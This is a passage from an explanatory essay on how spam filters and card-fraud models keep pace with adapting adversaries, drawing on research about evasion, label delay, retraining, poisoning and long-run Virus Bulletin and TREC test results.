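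The 25,000 messages are few by a spammer's standards, since Storm's operators tried to send millions a day. But the search would take 17 days at one test a minute, and a filter that engineers retrain every week would have changed twice before the search finished. A faster search might finish in time, but the provider might notice the traffic. Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer tests. They ended by asking whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today would be of any use tomorrow. Their proofs apply only to a fixed filter, so they can't settle that question.

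### Releasing a filter that anticipates the reply

An email provider usually has to release its filter before it sees how spammers will respond. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. The provider leads by choosing the filter's weights, and the senders follow by rewriting their mail. The best filter is the one that minimizes the provider's loss after the senders have made their best reply.

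A spammer wants sales, so he gains nothing from confusing the filter in ways that hurt the provider but don't sell anything. A provider that prepares for the most damaging attack imaginable may therefore end up with a worse filter than one that prepares for the attack most profitable to spammers.

Finding the best filter means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is very hard in general. Brückner and Scheffer proved that the two problems reduce to one under three conditions. The penalty for rewriting a message must grow with the square of the distance between the old and new versions, the senders' loss must be a smooth, convex function of the filter's score, and senders must be able to produce any combination of feature values. The senders' best reply then moves each message along the direction of the filter's weights, by an amount that depends on the message's score. Standard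 software can search for a solution, but it may find one that is best only among nearby alternatives.

Some of the model's assumptions fit email poorly. A real message either contains a word or doesn't, so its author can't choose arbitrary feature values. The model also treats all senders, honest and dishonest, as one player who sees the whole filter and responds rationally. In a follow-up, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) called it usually pessimistic to assume that this player is fully informed, since neither email providers nor card companies fully disclose their defences.

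The 2012 paper studied games in which both sides move at once, without seeing the other's choice. It gave conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium, after Kanzow found a flaw in his two co-authors' earlier proof. Uniqueness matters because if the two sides aim for different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues suggested that when a provider keeps updating its filter with new mail, a series of these games describes the contest better than a single leader-follower game.

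Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of email from 1999 to 2010. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest 4,000 messages in a collection, then applied it to the later mail. Their best version significantly outperformed ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and did worse in 5. Against an earlier filter based on simultaneous moves, it was nearly even, at 16 to 14. The advantage was slight in a collection that covered only about three months, presumably because spam had little time to change, and it shrank as the filters got more training examples.

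The filters were never retrained during the test, so some were tested on mail seven years newer than their training data. The experiment shows that a filter designed with an adversary in mind stays effective longer, but not how much this helps a provider that retrains anyway.

Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, made that comparison for antivirus software. They altered known malware until the current classifier missed it, then added the altered examples to the training data. This made the classifier more robust against such alterations, but the examples were generally poor predictions of the malware that appeared next. Learning how malware families had changed in the past and projecting similar changes forward worked better. Compared with ordinary retraining, this method raised the detection rate by up to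 10% in some cases on the antivirus company's own data, but only slightly on a public dataset. Malware authors work under different constraints from spammers, so the result may not carry over. It does show a weakness in any defence that assumes an optimal opponent, because real criminals may pick another method that works well enough.

### Testing cards and imitating customers

A thief risks more by testing a fraud model than a spammer does by testing a spam filter. A spammer can open a free account and send himself thousands of messages, but if a thief tries suspicious payments on a stolen card, the issuer may block it.

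Thieves make test payments mainly to find out which cards work. In card testing, someone with a list of stolen card numbers makes a very small online purchase with each and keeps the numbers that the issuers approve. An approval also shows the thief that a payment of that kind gets past the fraud model, but a refusal is less informative because the card may have expired. If the thief makes many small payments at one shop in quick succession, the shop or its payment company can detect them with velocity features that count attempts per merchant instead of per card.

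A thief with a working card can adjust how he uses it. Brückner and Scheffer described fraudsters who choose the size of each payment, the daily total and the type of shop to avoid triggering an alert. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (2018) gives the example of a fraudster who replaces one large payment with many small ones. That may help against a model that relies mainly on amounts, but it makes him easier to detect with a model that counts payments.

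A more thorough thief would imitate the customer's usual spending, because payments that fit it are hard to catch. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool that disguised frauds this way and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks. They confirmed that such attacks were feasible and measured their cost to the attacker.

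A later study, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), varied how much the attacker knew about the bank's system. An attacker who can't see the bank's model can train a surrogate model and design frauds that pass it. Such frauds often pass the bank's model too, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. On two sets of real bank data, between 60% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the bank's system made little difference unless the attacker knew everything about it, so keeping the details secret may protect a bank less than it expects.

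These alarming success rates don't measure how much a bank would lose. Suppose the shoe buyer usually spends about €60 at a time. A thief who imitates her has to give up the €600 purchase he would have preferred, so even an undetected fraud brings in less. He also needs to learn her habits before she or the bank notices something is wrong.

Laboratory attacks on other kinds of model can be even harder to translate into theft. Researchers developed many of them on images, where an attacker can alter almost any pixel. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted such methods to fraud data, in which each case is a row of separate facts. A thief can choose the amount of his own payment, but he can't rewrite the customer's average over the past year. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points to these constraints and adds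 that most published attacks target a fixed system, while many real systems process a continuous stream of new data. A success rate against a fixed model shows how well an attack works before the bank responds.

However, retraining can't counter every kind of imitation. Sethi and Kantardzic discussed attackers who learn so much about legitimate cases that they can copy them perfectly. The old features no longer separate legitimate cases from attacks, and new labels don't help. Engineers have to find other information, such as which phone or computer the payment came from. Even device data is of little use in an authorised payment scam, where the real customer sends the money from her own phone. Sethi and Kantardzic argued that, to avoid perfect imitation, a defender should accept a model that is slightly easier to evade if its failures remain easy to detect and repair.

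## Freshness: labels, delay and the retraining loop

Engineers keep a classifier current through a retraining loop, in which they collect new labels, train a new version of the model, test it, release it and monitor the results. Collecting labels is often the slowest step, because reliable labels for payments can take weeks to arrive.

### Where the labels come from

Recipients label email when they mark a message as spam or move one out of the junk folder. These reports can arrive within minutes, but they reflect what people think of a message, and some people report newsletters they signed up for. Spam traps, which are addresses nobody has a legitimate reason to write to, avoid this problem. However, they supply only spam, so a provider that relies on them may have plenty of fresh spam and only old examples of legitimate mail.

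Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, found that this imbalance can ruin a filter. Using eight months of one person's mail, about 160,000 messages, they trained a filter on recent spam and older legitimate mail. The filter caught nearly all the spam but blocked far more legitimate messages, even when the legitimate mail it was trained on was only a month or two old.

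The filter had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam. Email headers, the technical lines that record a message's route, contain many clues to its date, such as the names of mail servers and the version numbers of their software. All the recent training messages were spam, so the filter treated signs of a recent date as evidence of spam. The researchers found these clues by training the same filter to separate new messages from old ones. After they removed the clues, fresh examples of one kind of mail became useful again. Deleting the headers altogether also fixed the problem, but it made the filter's overall error about ten times as large.

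Card issuers get some labels quickly but most late. Investigators phone the holders of suspicious cards and record the answers the same day. When they confirm a fraud, they also check the card's other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. But they can call only a few customers, and the issuer has to wait for labels on all other payments. It can label a payment as fraud if the cardholder disputes it, and assumes the payment was genuine if nobody has complained after a set period, so a fraud nobody notices gets the wrong label.

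Verification latency is the time between a payment and its reliable label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave a month as an example. Online shops and the companies that process their payments face a similar wait, because they learn of many frauds only through chargebacks.

### Training, testing and releasing a new version

Engineers have to decide how far back the training data should go. A few days of payments contain little fraud, but a long history includes methods that thieves have abandoned. One solution is a sliding window, which adds the newest day's data and drops the oldest. Another is to train a separate model on each day's data and average the scores.

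In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, engineers usually retrained the model every evening, once enough of the investigators' verdicts had come in. Investigators could also write a rule by hand to stop a new kind of fraud. SpamAssassin changed more slowly. Its developers released 25 versions from 2002 to 2010, or about one every four months (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). The gap between its main releases grew from nine months in 2002–03 to 29 months in 2007–09. Between releases, the filter still got newer information from the outside blocklists it consulted.

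Some engineers wait for evidence of change before they retrain. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, proposed a monitor for phishing classifiers. It measures how closely each new case resembles known phishing and known legitimate examples, and combines this with the classifier's confidence. A build-up of unusual cases suggests that the model needs retraining, while a single very unusual case suggests a misclassification. Waiting for a build-up avoids needless retraining, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought this kind of approach best suited to abrupt changes and recommended continuous updates where the data change gradually.

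The next step is to test the new version on mail or payments that arrived after its training data. If engineers instead split a year's messages at random, copies of the same spam campaign may end up in both the training and test data, making the model look better than it is. Similarly, stolen cards are often used more than once, so a model trained with card numbers could memorise the stolen ones and do well on old data. In practice, the bank would have blocked each card after detecting the first fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore left card numbers out of their models' inputs.

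Even a good test can miss a fault, so a careful provider releases the new version in stages. It can first let the new model score live traffic without acting on the scores, and compare the verdicts with the old model's. If nothing looks wrong, the new model takes over for perhaps 1% of customers, and then for more. If the old filter junked two in every thousand of an airline's booking confirmations and the new one junked 40, the engineers would switch back to the old version, which is called a rollback, and look for the cause.

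Verification latency makes fraud models hard to monitor after release. Each evening the bank knows how many of the cards its investigators checked were fraudulent, but not yet how many frauds the model missed. The count of frauds found can also mislead, because it depends on how much fraud there is to find. In the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, all the models they compared over time seemed to improve in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. A bank that had released a new model that month might have credited the model with an improvement that came from the increase in fraud.

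### How fast filters go stale

Calais Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages that spam traps collected between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules that examine message content, and calculated how many of each release's new rules a message matched on average.

The new rules matched most often around the time of their release and less often afterwards. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had worked from spam they had already seen, and spammers soon changed their messages. The only exception to the decline was the 2009 release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted to it.

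Spammers kept using some tricks after filters began to detect them. They gradually gave up one way of hiding words with HTML after SpamAssassin began to detect it in 2004, but illegal characters in subject lines became more common after the filter began to detect them, and declined only after 2008. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that several generations of spam circulate at once, partly because some senders keep using old software. Their study included no legitimate mail, and it doesn't show how much more spam reached inboxes, since a message can match fewer rules and still score above the threshold.

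Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, reported much larger losses in accuracy. They trained filters on each of five public collections of email from 2000 to 2010, then tested them on the other four. The filters misclassified fewer than 5% of messages when the training and test messages came from the same collection. On other collections, one version of naive Bayes misclassified between 6% and 49%.

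The 49% error rate came from a filter trained on mail from 2010 and tested on mail sent to a linguists' mailing list in 2000. The collections differ in who received the mail as well as when, so a filter can fail on one without being out of date, and the 49% doesn't measure ageing. Another filter, trained on mail from 2007, caught 86% of the 2010 spam and 97% of the 2018 spam in a separate archive. Those rates don't prove that it stayed up to date, because it also flagged between 27% and 74% of the legitimate mail in the other collections, and a filter that flags so much will catch most spam of any age.

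Text messages raise the same difficulty. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses spam texts that people reported on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart, Weibo, between 2018 and 2023. It tests models trained on data up to different years. The table gives the share of spam each model caught in the first quarter of the year shown.

| Training data up to | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
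| 2012 | 77.7% | 60.3% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 68.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |

The 2012 model had caught 99% of the spam in a test on its own collection, so its performance fell sharply. Age can't fully explain the drop, because the 2015 model did worse than the 2012 model in every column. The 2012 collection held only 747 spam messages, all in English, while the later spam was in dozens of languages. The 2018 model was the first trained on spam reported on Twitter and Weibo, the source of all the test messages. Its scores may also overstate how well it works. A similar model, trained on all the data, flagged 71% of the legitimate messages in one test because its training data contained so few of them.

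The newest measurement suggests a milder decline. In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) built a detector that examines an email's links and, if these leave doubt, its text. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It scored 0.986 on messages from the same collections as its training data, and between 0.92 and 0.98 on phishing from individual years between 2015 and 2025. But the legitimate mail in the yearly tests was old mail from the energy company Enron, so the detector may have been helped by the difference in age between the legitimate mail and the phishing, the same kind of clue that misled the filter of Martins da Cruz and Cormack.

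Some detectors in neighbouring fields become outdated much faster. For example, some malware uses an algorithm to generate the names of the web domains through which it contacts its operators. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors trained on such names from 2023 had low error rates at first but deteriorated rapidly on names one or two years newer. Criminals can replace the algorithm entirely because no victim has to read the names, whereas a spam message has to make sense to its reader.

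Studying mail sent to one address helps isolate the effect of the training data's age. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on one month's mail at a time, using progressively older months, and always tested it on the latest month. They measured how often the filter gave a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. In one person's mailbox, which covered eight months, this happened in 2 of every 10,000 pairs with fresh training data and in 10 to 20 with the oldest. In a second person's mailbox, the rate rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 per 10,000 over about ten months, which was within the margin of error. They concluded that a filter doesn't always need recent mail, though they had tested only one kind of filter on two mailboxes, each covering less than a year.

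These results don't necessarily contradict the SpamAssassin study. SpamAssassin publishes its rules, so spammers can read what to avoid. They couldn't study a filter that existed only in an experiment on one person's mail, so its slow decline reflects changes in spam that weren't aimed at evading it. A filter that protects millions of people should decline faster.

### Learning from a hundred cards a day

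Card issuers have the added problem that their freshest labels are their least typical, because investigators check only payments that already look suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested whether a bank should train one model on the investigators' verdicts and another on the late labels. They used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. They described the data as covering three years, but the two periods they used, in 2013–14 and 2014–15, add up to 432 days.

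In their main experiment, they assumed that investigators checked 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. One random forest learned from the investigators' verdicts of the past 15 days. Another learned from the eight most recent days of payments with late labels. The researchers then averaged the two results:

probability of fraud = ½ × probability from the investigators' cases + ½ × probability from the late labels

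Investigators checked the 100 cards with the highest fraud probabilities, and their verdicts became training data for the next day. The table shows how many of the 100 cards were fraudulent on an average day, for this and other ways of using the labels.

| Training data | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, averaged | 35 | 37 |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 32 | 32 |
| All labels from the past week, without delay | 25 | 30 |
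| Both kinds of label in one model | 22 | 25 |
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 |

For the same number of phone calls, the separate models found 12 or 13 more fraudulent cards a day than a single model trained on everything. In the single model, the late labels greatly outnumbered the investigators' verdicts, so the verdicts had little influence.

No bank could build the model in the third row, because it would need the correct label for every payment immediately, but it is useful for measuring the effect of delay. The main difference between it and the model in the last row is that its training payments were about a week newer, and it found four or five more fraudulent cards per hundred. It still did worse than the two separate models. Its training data consisted mostly of ordinary payments, which made it better at ranking all payments but worse at picking the hundred most suspicious.

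The researchers repeated the experiment with a delay of 15 days and more days of training data. The separate models now found 38 fraudulent cards per hundred in both periods. A model updated daily, but only with late labels, found 24. A model trained only once found 20 in the first period and 23 in the second. Daily retraining therefore helped only a little without recent labels, at least over periods of ten months or less.

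Recent labels were also valuable when fraud changed suddenly, which the researchers simulated by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the change, the number of fraudulent cards found fell by 12.5% with late labels alone and by 7.7% with the separate models. With enough investigators to check 300 cards a day instead of 100, the separate models went from 40% to 48% of the best result possible with that number of checks.

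These figures come from replaying old payments, and they varied widely from day to day. Another bank might gain more or less from the method. But the comparison is more realistic than most earlier studies, which assumed that every label was available the next morning.

### What a slow response costs

Suppose thieves discover a method that the current model misses nine times out of ten. They use it 200 times a day, for $100 each time. The bank loses

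200 × $100 × 0.9 = $18,000 a day.

The bank loses $540,000 if a model that stops the method takes 30 days to arrive, and $54,000 if it takes three days.

A bank that can train, test and release a model in three days still needs 30 days to respond to new frauds if its labels come from complaints that take 27 days to arrive. Faster computers would hardly help, but a few phone calls on the first day might, if they gave the engineers enough examples to train on or let an investigator write a rule.

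Thieves will also look for another method once the new model stops this one. If they find one every 60 days, a bank that takes 30 days to respond is exposed half the time and loses an average of $9,000 a day. A bank that responds in three days is exposed 5% of the time and loses an average of $900 a day. The faster response doesn't stop thieves from adapting, but they make a tenth as much from each new method.

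Responding faster also has risks. Cutting the delay from 30 days to three saves $486,000 on the original fraud. But if the bank does this by skipping tests, the new model might wrongly refuse an extra 1% of a million genuine payments a day. At $5 per refusal, the bank would lose $50,000 a day, so within ten days it would lose more than it saved. If the bank had first used the model for only 1% of its customers, the same fault would have cost $500 a day while engineers looked for it.

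### Blocked payments have no outcome

A classifier also affects the data that engineers later use to train its replacement. If a bank refuses a payment, no money moves and nobody files a dispute, so the bank never learns whether the payment was fraudulent.

This can make a successful model's successor worse. Suppose thieves start buying gift cards at night, and the bank's model learns to refuse such purchases. A few months later, the payments that went through include almost no fraudulent gift card purchases. A new model trained only on those payments would rate gift card purchases at night as low risk, and the bank would start approving the thieves' purchases again. The bank could instead label every refused payment as fraud, but then the new model would repeat all the old one's false positives.

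Stripe addressed the problem by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. Suppose a company would normally block 10,000 payments a month and releases 5% of them at random. Of the 500 released, 300 turn out to be fraudulent and 200 genuine. Each released payment represents 20 that the company would normally block, so it can estimate that 6,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and 4,000 were genuine. At $100 each, the 300 frauds cost $30,000. In return, the company learns that about four in ten of its refusals are mistakes, and it gets reliable labels for payments whose outcomes it would otherwise never see.

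This calculation works only if the choice is random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a similar correction on the investigators' verdicts, giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators were less likely to check. This made the results worse in 2014–15, when the model trained on those verdicts found 26 fraudulent cards per hundred instead of 32. The system had selected payments because they looked fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases the model most needed to learn from. The correction worked when the researchers instead chose payments at random from those above €500.

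A bank that relies on phone calls to check payments can't easily copy Stripe. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues said that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, since every such call leaves a riskier card unchecked. Email providers have an easier remedy in the junk folder, where recipients can find a message wrongly marked as spam and correct the label. Recipients can't make that correction if the provider's server refuses the message outright.

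### Poisoned labels

The retraining loop also lets adversaries make the next model worse by supplying misleading examples or labels, which is called poisoning. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 on SpamBayes, the filter based on Paul Graham's method. Their attacker sends messages full of ordinary dictionary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and the filter then learns to associate ordinary words with spam. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off.

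A small number of messages can have a large effect. Suppose a naive Bayes filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "agenda" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.2. The attacker now adds 100 spam messages that each contain the whole dictionary. "Agenda" appears in 110 of 5,100 spam messages, and its ratio rises to

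(110 / 5,100) ÷ (50 / 5,000) ≈ 2.16.

The word is now weak evidence of spam. Starting from even odds, the filter calculates odds of about 2,200 to 1 that a legitimate message with ten such words is spam, although the attacker supplied only 1% of the training data. Nelson and colleagues also found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

They also tested defences, including one that tried out each new training message and rejected it if it made the filter less accurate. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues recount that two defences worked against the dictionary attack, but that an attacker with additional knowledge would be harder to stop. Such an attacker might know roughly what a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, will say and use only the words likely to appear in it. The filter would then work normally on everything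 else, so nobody would have an obvious reason to suspect it.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that learn from spam reports on social networks. When they added random harmless messages labelled as spam, making up to 5% of the spam examples, the share of spam the model missed rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. They considered 5% a realistic upper limit because their 76,577 spam messages came from 60,941 accounts, and an attacker might control a few hundred. A targeted attack, in which they inserted a company's name, such as Google's, into harmless messages and labelled them as spam, did much more damage. When these messages made up 1% of the spam examples, the model wrongly flagged up to 54% of harmless messages containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

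The attack also worked when the researchers added the name to real spam, and a human checking those reports would have no reason to reject them. Li and colleagues suggested using a list of well-known company names to clean the reports before training. That would protect large companies better than small ones that aren't on the list.

Spammers have also tried to poison Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, one of RETVec's developers at Google, wrote in 2018 that advanced groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping that the next classifier would let it through. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The defences he recommended fit into ordinary retraining. A provider can limit how much any one user or internet address contributes to the training data, compare a new model's output with the old model's before release, and keep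 a set of examples with trusted labels that every new version must classify correctly. That set needs new examples from time to time, because otherwise it only tests whether the filter still catches old spam.

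## Parity defined, and measured on email

Parity is a state in which harm relative to traffic stays level or falls over years while adversaries keep adapting. For spam, the simplest measure of harm is the number of spam messages that reach people's inboxes. The traffic to compare it with is legitimate mail. If the comparison were with all mail, spammers could make a filter look better just by sending more spam for it to block. The measure is therefore

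missed spam per legitimate message = (spam sent ÷ legitimate messages) × (1 − catch rate),

where the catch rate is the share of spam that the filter stops.

### What has to stay level

A constant catch rate doesn't guarantee parity. If spammers send someone 100 messages a day, a filter that catches 99% of them lets one through. If they start sending 1,000 a day and the catch rate stays the same, ten get through. To keep the number at one, engineers have to raise the catch rate to 99.9%.

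| Spam sent per day | Catch rate | Spam in the inbox | Legitimate messages | Missed spam per 100 legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Parity also does not mean a constant amount of harm. In the fourth row, twice as much spam arrives as in the first, but so does twice as much legitimate mail, so the defender has kept up. In the last row, the inbox still gets one spam message a day, but its owner receives so little legitimate mail that spam is a much larger share of what she reads.

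A filter can also make spamming more expensive without achieving parity. If the cost of getting a message into an inbox doubles while the profit on each sale triples, spammers have a reason to send more, and inboxes may get worse. Rented botnets made sending spam cheaper in the 2000s, but a filter that improved fast enough could still have kept inboxes as they were.

Parity is a weaker result than victory, which would mean that spammers gave up. It can only be observed while spammers keep trying, because a clean inbox doesn't show that the filter can keep up if nobody is sending spam.

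Parity also requires that the false positive rate and the spending per legitimate message don't rise. Any provider can reduce missed spam by lowering its threshold, but if it then loses one legitimate message in 100 instead of one in 10,000, it has only exchanged one harm for another. A provider that has to double its spending per customer every two years to keep missed spam steady is slowly losing.

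### Spam's share of email

Spam's share of all email gives the first part of the formula. If the share is 80%, there are 80 spam messages for every 20 legitimate ones, or 400 for every 100.

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam per 100 legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 10% | about 11 |
| 2007 | up to 80% | up to 400 |
| 2024 | 47.27% | 90 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 82 |

The first two figures are rounded estimates. The last two come from *Spam and phishing in 2025*, an annual report by the Russian security company Kaspersky. When it announced the newest figure, Kaspersky (2026) said its definition of spam can include scams, phishing and malware as well as unsolicited advertising.

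Small changes in a series like this mean little. Kaspersky's figure stayed around 43.5% for most of 2025, then averaged 49.26% in the last quarter, a bigger change than the one between 2024 and 2025. Another estimate for 2025 is 51.8%.

Each company also sees only part of the world's mail. In December 2025 Kaspersky classed 51.80% of global email as spam, but only 36.49% of email in the Russian part of the internet. It traced 32.50% of the year's spam to Russia and 10.57% to the United States. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) found almost the reverse in a May 2026 test, with 3.76% from Russia and 41.26% from the United States. A few months are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the two sets of mail were probably very different.

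Kaspersky can count only the spam it recognises. If it recognised 90% of all spam, and spam made up 50% of email, it would report 45%. That error is tolerable in an estimate of how much spam people send, but the same count can't be used to measure harm, because the spam it misses is the most likely to have reached an inbox.

The fall from about 80% to about 45% is too large for these problems to explain easily, and it made filtering much easier. Spam's share of email had risen from 1998 to 2007, which made filtering harder. An inbox with no filter in 1998 would have received about 11 spam messages per 100 legitimate ones. By 2007 a filter had to catch more than 97% of spam to keep an inbox at that level. With the fall since then, a filter whose catch rate stayed the same would let through about a fifth as much spam per legitimate message.

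### TREC and the learning filters

The catch rate, the second part of the formula, is harder to measure because somebody has to know the correct label of every message. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research evaluations supported by the American government, ran a spam track from 2005 to 2007 to measure it. The first round tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*).

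In the tests that Cormack and Lynam describe in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, each filter received the messages one at a time, in chronological order. It gave a verdict and a score for each message, and the testers then told it the correct label so that it could learn before the next one. For tests on private mail, researchers handed over their software and got back only a summary of the results, so nobody had to publish personal email. Other tests used a rare public collection of legitimate mail with recent spam mixed in. The two kinds of test gave similar results.

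A filter based on file compression unexpectedly did better than the established machine-learning filters. Compression software shortens a text by exploiting patterns found in earlier text. The filter used one compression model trained on spam and another trained on legitimate mail, and it classified a new message as spam if the spam model shortened it more. Because the models worked on sequences of characters or bits rather than whole words, spellings like "v.ia.g.ra" had little effect on the filter.

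The TREC researchers also found old and new mail equally easy to filter. That is evidence for parity, since filters should have done worse on newer mail if spammers had been pulling ahead. But the tests gave the filters two advantages. First, the spammers had written their messages to get past other filters and could not respond to the ones being tested. Second, the filters were given the right answer after every message, which is better feedback than any real user provides. The organisers reduced the second advantage in later rounds. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) covers a round that introduced delayed feedback, and *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack) lists four kinds of feedback.

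Disagreement over what counts as spam also limits how precise any such test can be. Cormack noted in his 2008 review that people may disagree about as many as 3% of messages. A catch rate of 99.98% can therefore be meaningful only for mail whose label hardly anyone would dispute.

### Seventeen years of Virus Bulletin tests

Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products, has measured working spam filters since 2009. For the first test, it sent three weeks of its own staff's email through six products. Grooten (2009), in *Anti-spam comparative review May 2009*, reported an average catch rate of 77.02% and an average false positive rate of 5.68%. Two unusual products distorted these averages. One, an add-on never meant to work alone, caught 27.63% of the spam. The other blocked 26.12% of the legitimate mail, almost certainly because it was misconfigured. The product with the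 best balance caught 94.83% of the spam and blocked 2.27% of the legitimate mail.

Two months later Virus Bulletin added 716,256 messages from Project Honey Pot, a large network of spam traps. Grooten (2009), in *Anti-spam comparative review July 2009*, found that every product did better on spam from the traps than on spam sent to Virus Bulletin's staff. Kaspersky's filter caught 98.17% of the trap spam and 80.81% of the staff's spam. Grooten guessed that companies receive a lot of unsolicited commercial mail aimed loosely at their line of business, which seldom ends up in a trap and doesn't look like typical spam.

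The filter that did best on staff mail missed 1,349 spam messages while the staff received 2,393 legitimate ones, or 56 per 100 legitimate messages. Going by spam's share of email, that ratio is about five times what an unfiltered inbox would have had in 1998. Virus Bulletin may have attracted more spam than most companies, and its staff's legitimate mail was hard to filter because it often discussed spam. Still, this direct measurement on real mail shows that filters had not kept up with the growth of spam at that company.

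Later results look far better. The table follows Bitdefender, a Romanian company whose filter took part from the beginning.

| Test | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 84.20% | 1.49% |
| July 2009 | 98.23% | 2.55% |
| September 2021 | 99.94% | 0% |
| December 2025 | 99.992% | 0% |
| March 2026 | 99.979% | 0% |
| June 2026 | 99.982% | 0% |

Most of the jump in 2009 came from the change in the test. On staff mail alone, Bitdefender's catch rate rose only from 84.20% to 89.36%, and its developers had fixed a fault that affected the first result. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), the filter missed just 25 spam messages and had no false positives. Its miss rate was about 6 in 10,000 in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021) and about 2 in 10,000 by June 2026. The recent figures depend on very few messages,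 though, since Bitdefender missed only about 18 of 97,781 spam messages in the June 2026 report.

Bitdefender is one of the strongest products, and others have had worse years. In November, Virus Bulletin (2012) announced that many products had improved after a decline in catch rates, but that they still lagged on phishing. The following March, Global Security Mag reported Virus Bulletin's hope that filters would "catch up more quickly this year". More recently, the security company Coro's filter caught 99.758% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), published in December. It caught only 92.759% in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), published in March, and 99.925% in June. At the March rate, a customer would have received almost 100 times as much spam as at the June rate. Such a drop may come from a fault in the set-up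 as well as from a spammer's new trick, but customers receive the extra spam in either case.

The standard for passing has risen. In 2009 a product only had to compare well with its competitors. iTnews' *Anti-spam vendors sail through Virus Bulletin tests* describes a later rule, under which the catch rate minus three times the false positive rate had to exceed 96. By 2015 the multiplier was five and the pass mark 98, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review September 2015*. That rule still applied in 2026.

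Nine of the 11 products with public results in June 2026 passed. They caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages, though one blocked two of 53 newsletters. Rspamd, a free filter, caught 68.013% of the spam and blocked 3.31% of the legitimate mail. SpamAssassin, also free, caught 64.26% in July 2009, though Grooten suspected that it was misconfigured. Good results on this test therefore come from products that a company maintains and supplies with data, and an organisation that installs free software may do much worse.

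Spammers were still adapting. One attacker in the June 2026 test used Jira, a service that companies use to handle support requests, to send a false warning about a suspended Danish web domain. The email came from Jira's real servers and passed sender checks. Another phishing message, probably sent from a hijacked business account, had its dangerous link inside an attached document. The nine products that passed the test still caught at least 99.5% of the messages with links to phishing or malware sites.

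### Why these scores flatter the filters

Virus Bulletin warned in its *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) that a 98% catch rate in the test did not mean a product would catch 98% of a customer's spam. At that time, about 9% of the test spam was still mail sent to Virus Bulletin's own addresses. In June 2026, all of it came from three outside suppliers, with Project Honey Pot providing 79%. The test had dropped the kind of spam on which filters did worst in 2009, so its results can't show whether the gap between trap spam and real spam has closed.

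Vendors can also keep their results private, and they did so for half of the products in the June 2026 test. Companies that expect a poor score have good reason to do this, so the published scores are probably better than average.

A score of no false positives is less impressive than it seems, because the test contains so little legitimate mail. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 400. The chance that it makes no mistake on 1,177 messages is

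(399/400)^1,177 ≈ 5%.

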